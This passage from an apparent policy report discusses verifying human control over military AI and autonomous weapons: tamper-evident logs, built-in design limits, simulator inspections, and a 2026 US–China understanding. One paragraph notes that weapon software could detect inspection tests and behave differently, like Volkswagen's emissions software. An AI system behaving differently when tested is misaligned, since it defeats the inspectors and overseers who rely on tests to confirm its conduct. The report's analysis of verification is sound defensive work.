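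Logs also solve the problem of advance notice if crews can't edit them, because a crew warned of an inspection can't change the mode it used in last week's attack. If 20 of 1,000 logged attacks went ahead without a required approval, auditors who examined 100 at random would have nearly a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 20.

Armed forces could make changes to their logs easier to detect. A computer can reduce a log to a short code, often called a fingerprint, that would almost certainly change if anyone altered even one entry. A force could give each day's fingerprint to an outside body without revealing the log. If a strike were later investigated, that body could check whether the log still matched its fingerprint. The check would detect changes made after the fingerprint was calculated, but not an entry that was false from the start or an attack that nobody logged.

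The force would also have to agree to show the log to outsiders. An enemy is unlikely to see it during a war, and a government accused of an unlawful attack may refuse to release it afterwards. A decision aid's log may also contain intelligence sources that even allies are not allowed to see.

If a drone loses contact and never returns, its crew's log can record what they ordered before launch, but not which vehicle the drone selected at the end. An onboard recorder could survive some crashes, but most explosions would probably destroy it.

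### Design limits and inspections

A limit built into a machine is easier to check than a setting. For example, engineers could leave out automatic mode, or require a physical key to connect a target list to a launcher. Someone could still modify the machine, but the work might take days instead of seconds and leave traces that inspectors could find.

Building the boundary into a weapon makes it less flexible. A force that expects incoming missiles wants automatic mode available at once, so it would probably accept a physical lock on that mode more readily for offensive weapons than for a defensive system like Patriot. A munition that aborts whenever it loses contact keeps a person involved, but the enemy can easily stop it by jamming the signal.

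It is also easier to prove from physical evidence that nobody could have intervened than that somebody did. The V2U drones recovered without modems are an example of the first case. If a treaty required weapons to carry a radio receiver, investigators could detect some violations from wreckage, but they could not confirm that an operator had used the receiver.

Inspectors could test a weapon's behaviour without reading its source code. The owner would connect the weapon to a simulator, and the inspectors would present it with targets and refuse approval to see whether it fired anyway. A digital fingerprint of the tested software would let them check later that weapons in the field carried the same version. Such tests can miss software that behaves differently when it is being tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that it had sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced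 pollution only during those tests. A weapon's software could do something similar, and its owner would have stronger reasons to hide it.

Inspecting a decision aid would be harder still. It may run on ordinary computers in several places, and whether it stays advisory depends on how people use its output. Blanchard and Bruun call the arrangements that determine who may authorise a system's use, under what conditions and with how much automation, "control architectures". An inspector would have to examine these arrangements by reading orders, watching shifts and interviewing staff, which few armed forces would allow a foreign government to do. For the foreseeable future, checks on decision aids will probably have to come mostly from within the state that uses them.

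### The US–China talks

US President Trump and Chinese President Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contained this agreement.

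The two governments' own descriptions were looser. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump said "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that the countries should keep AI "always under human control".

An understanding between the two countries could still be valuable because both have large armed forces and neither had joined the states calling for an immediate binding treaty in Geneva. Critics can also hold leaders to a public promise, even an unwritten one.

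But a promise to keep a human "involved" could refer to an officer who approves each attack, one who can veto it, or a commander who sent the weapon out two hours earlier. American policy already accepts the third as a form of human judgment for some weapons, so the United States could keep the promise without changing anything. China could do the same if it read the word similarly. Without a written text, neither country could show that the other had broken the agreement, even with a complete log of the attack.
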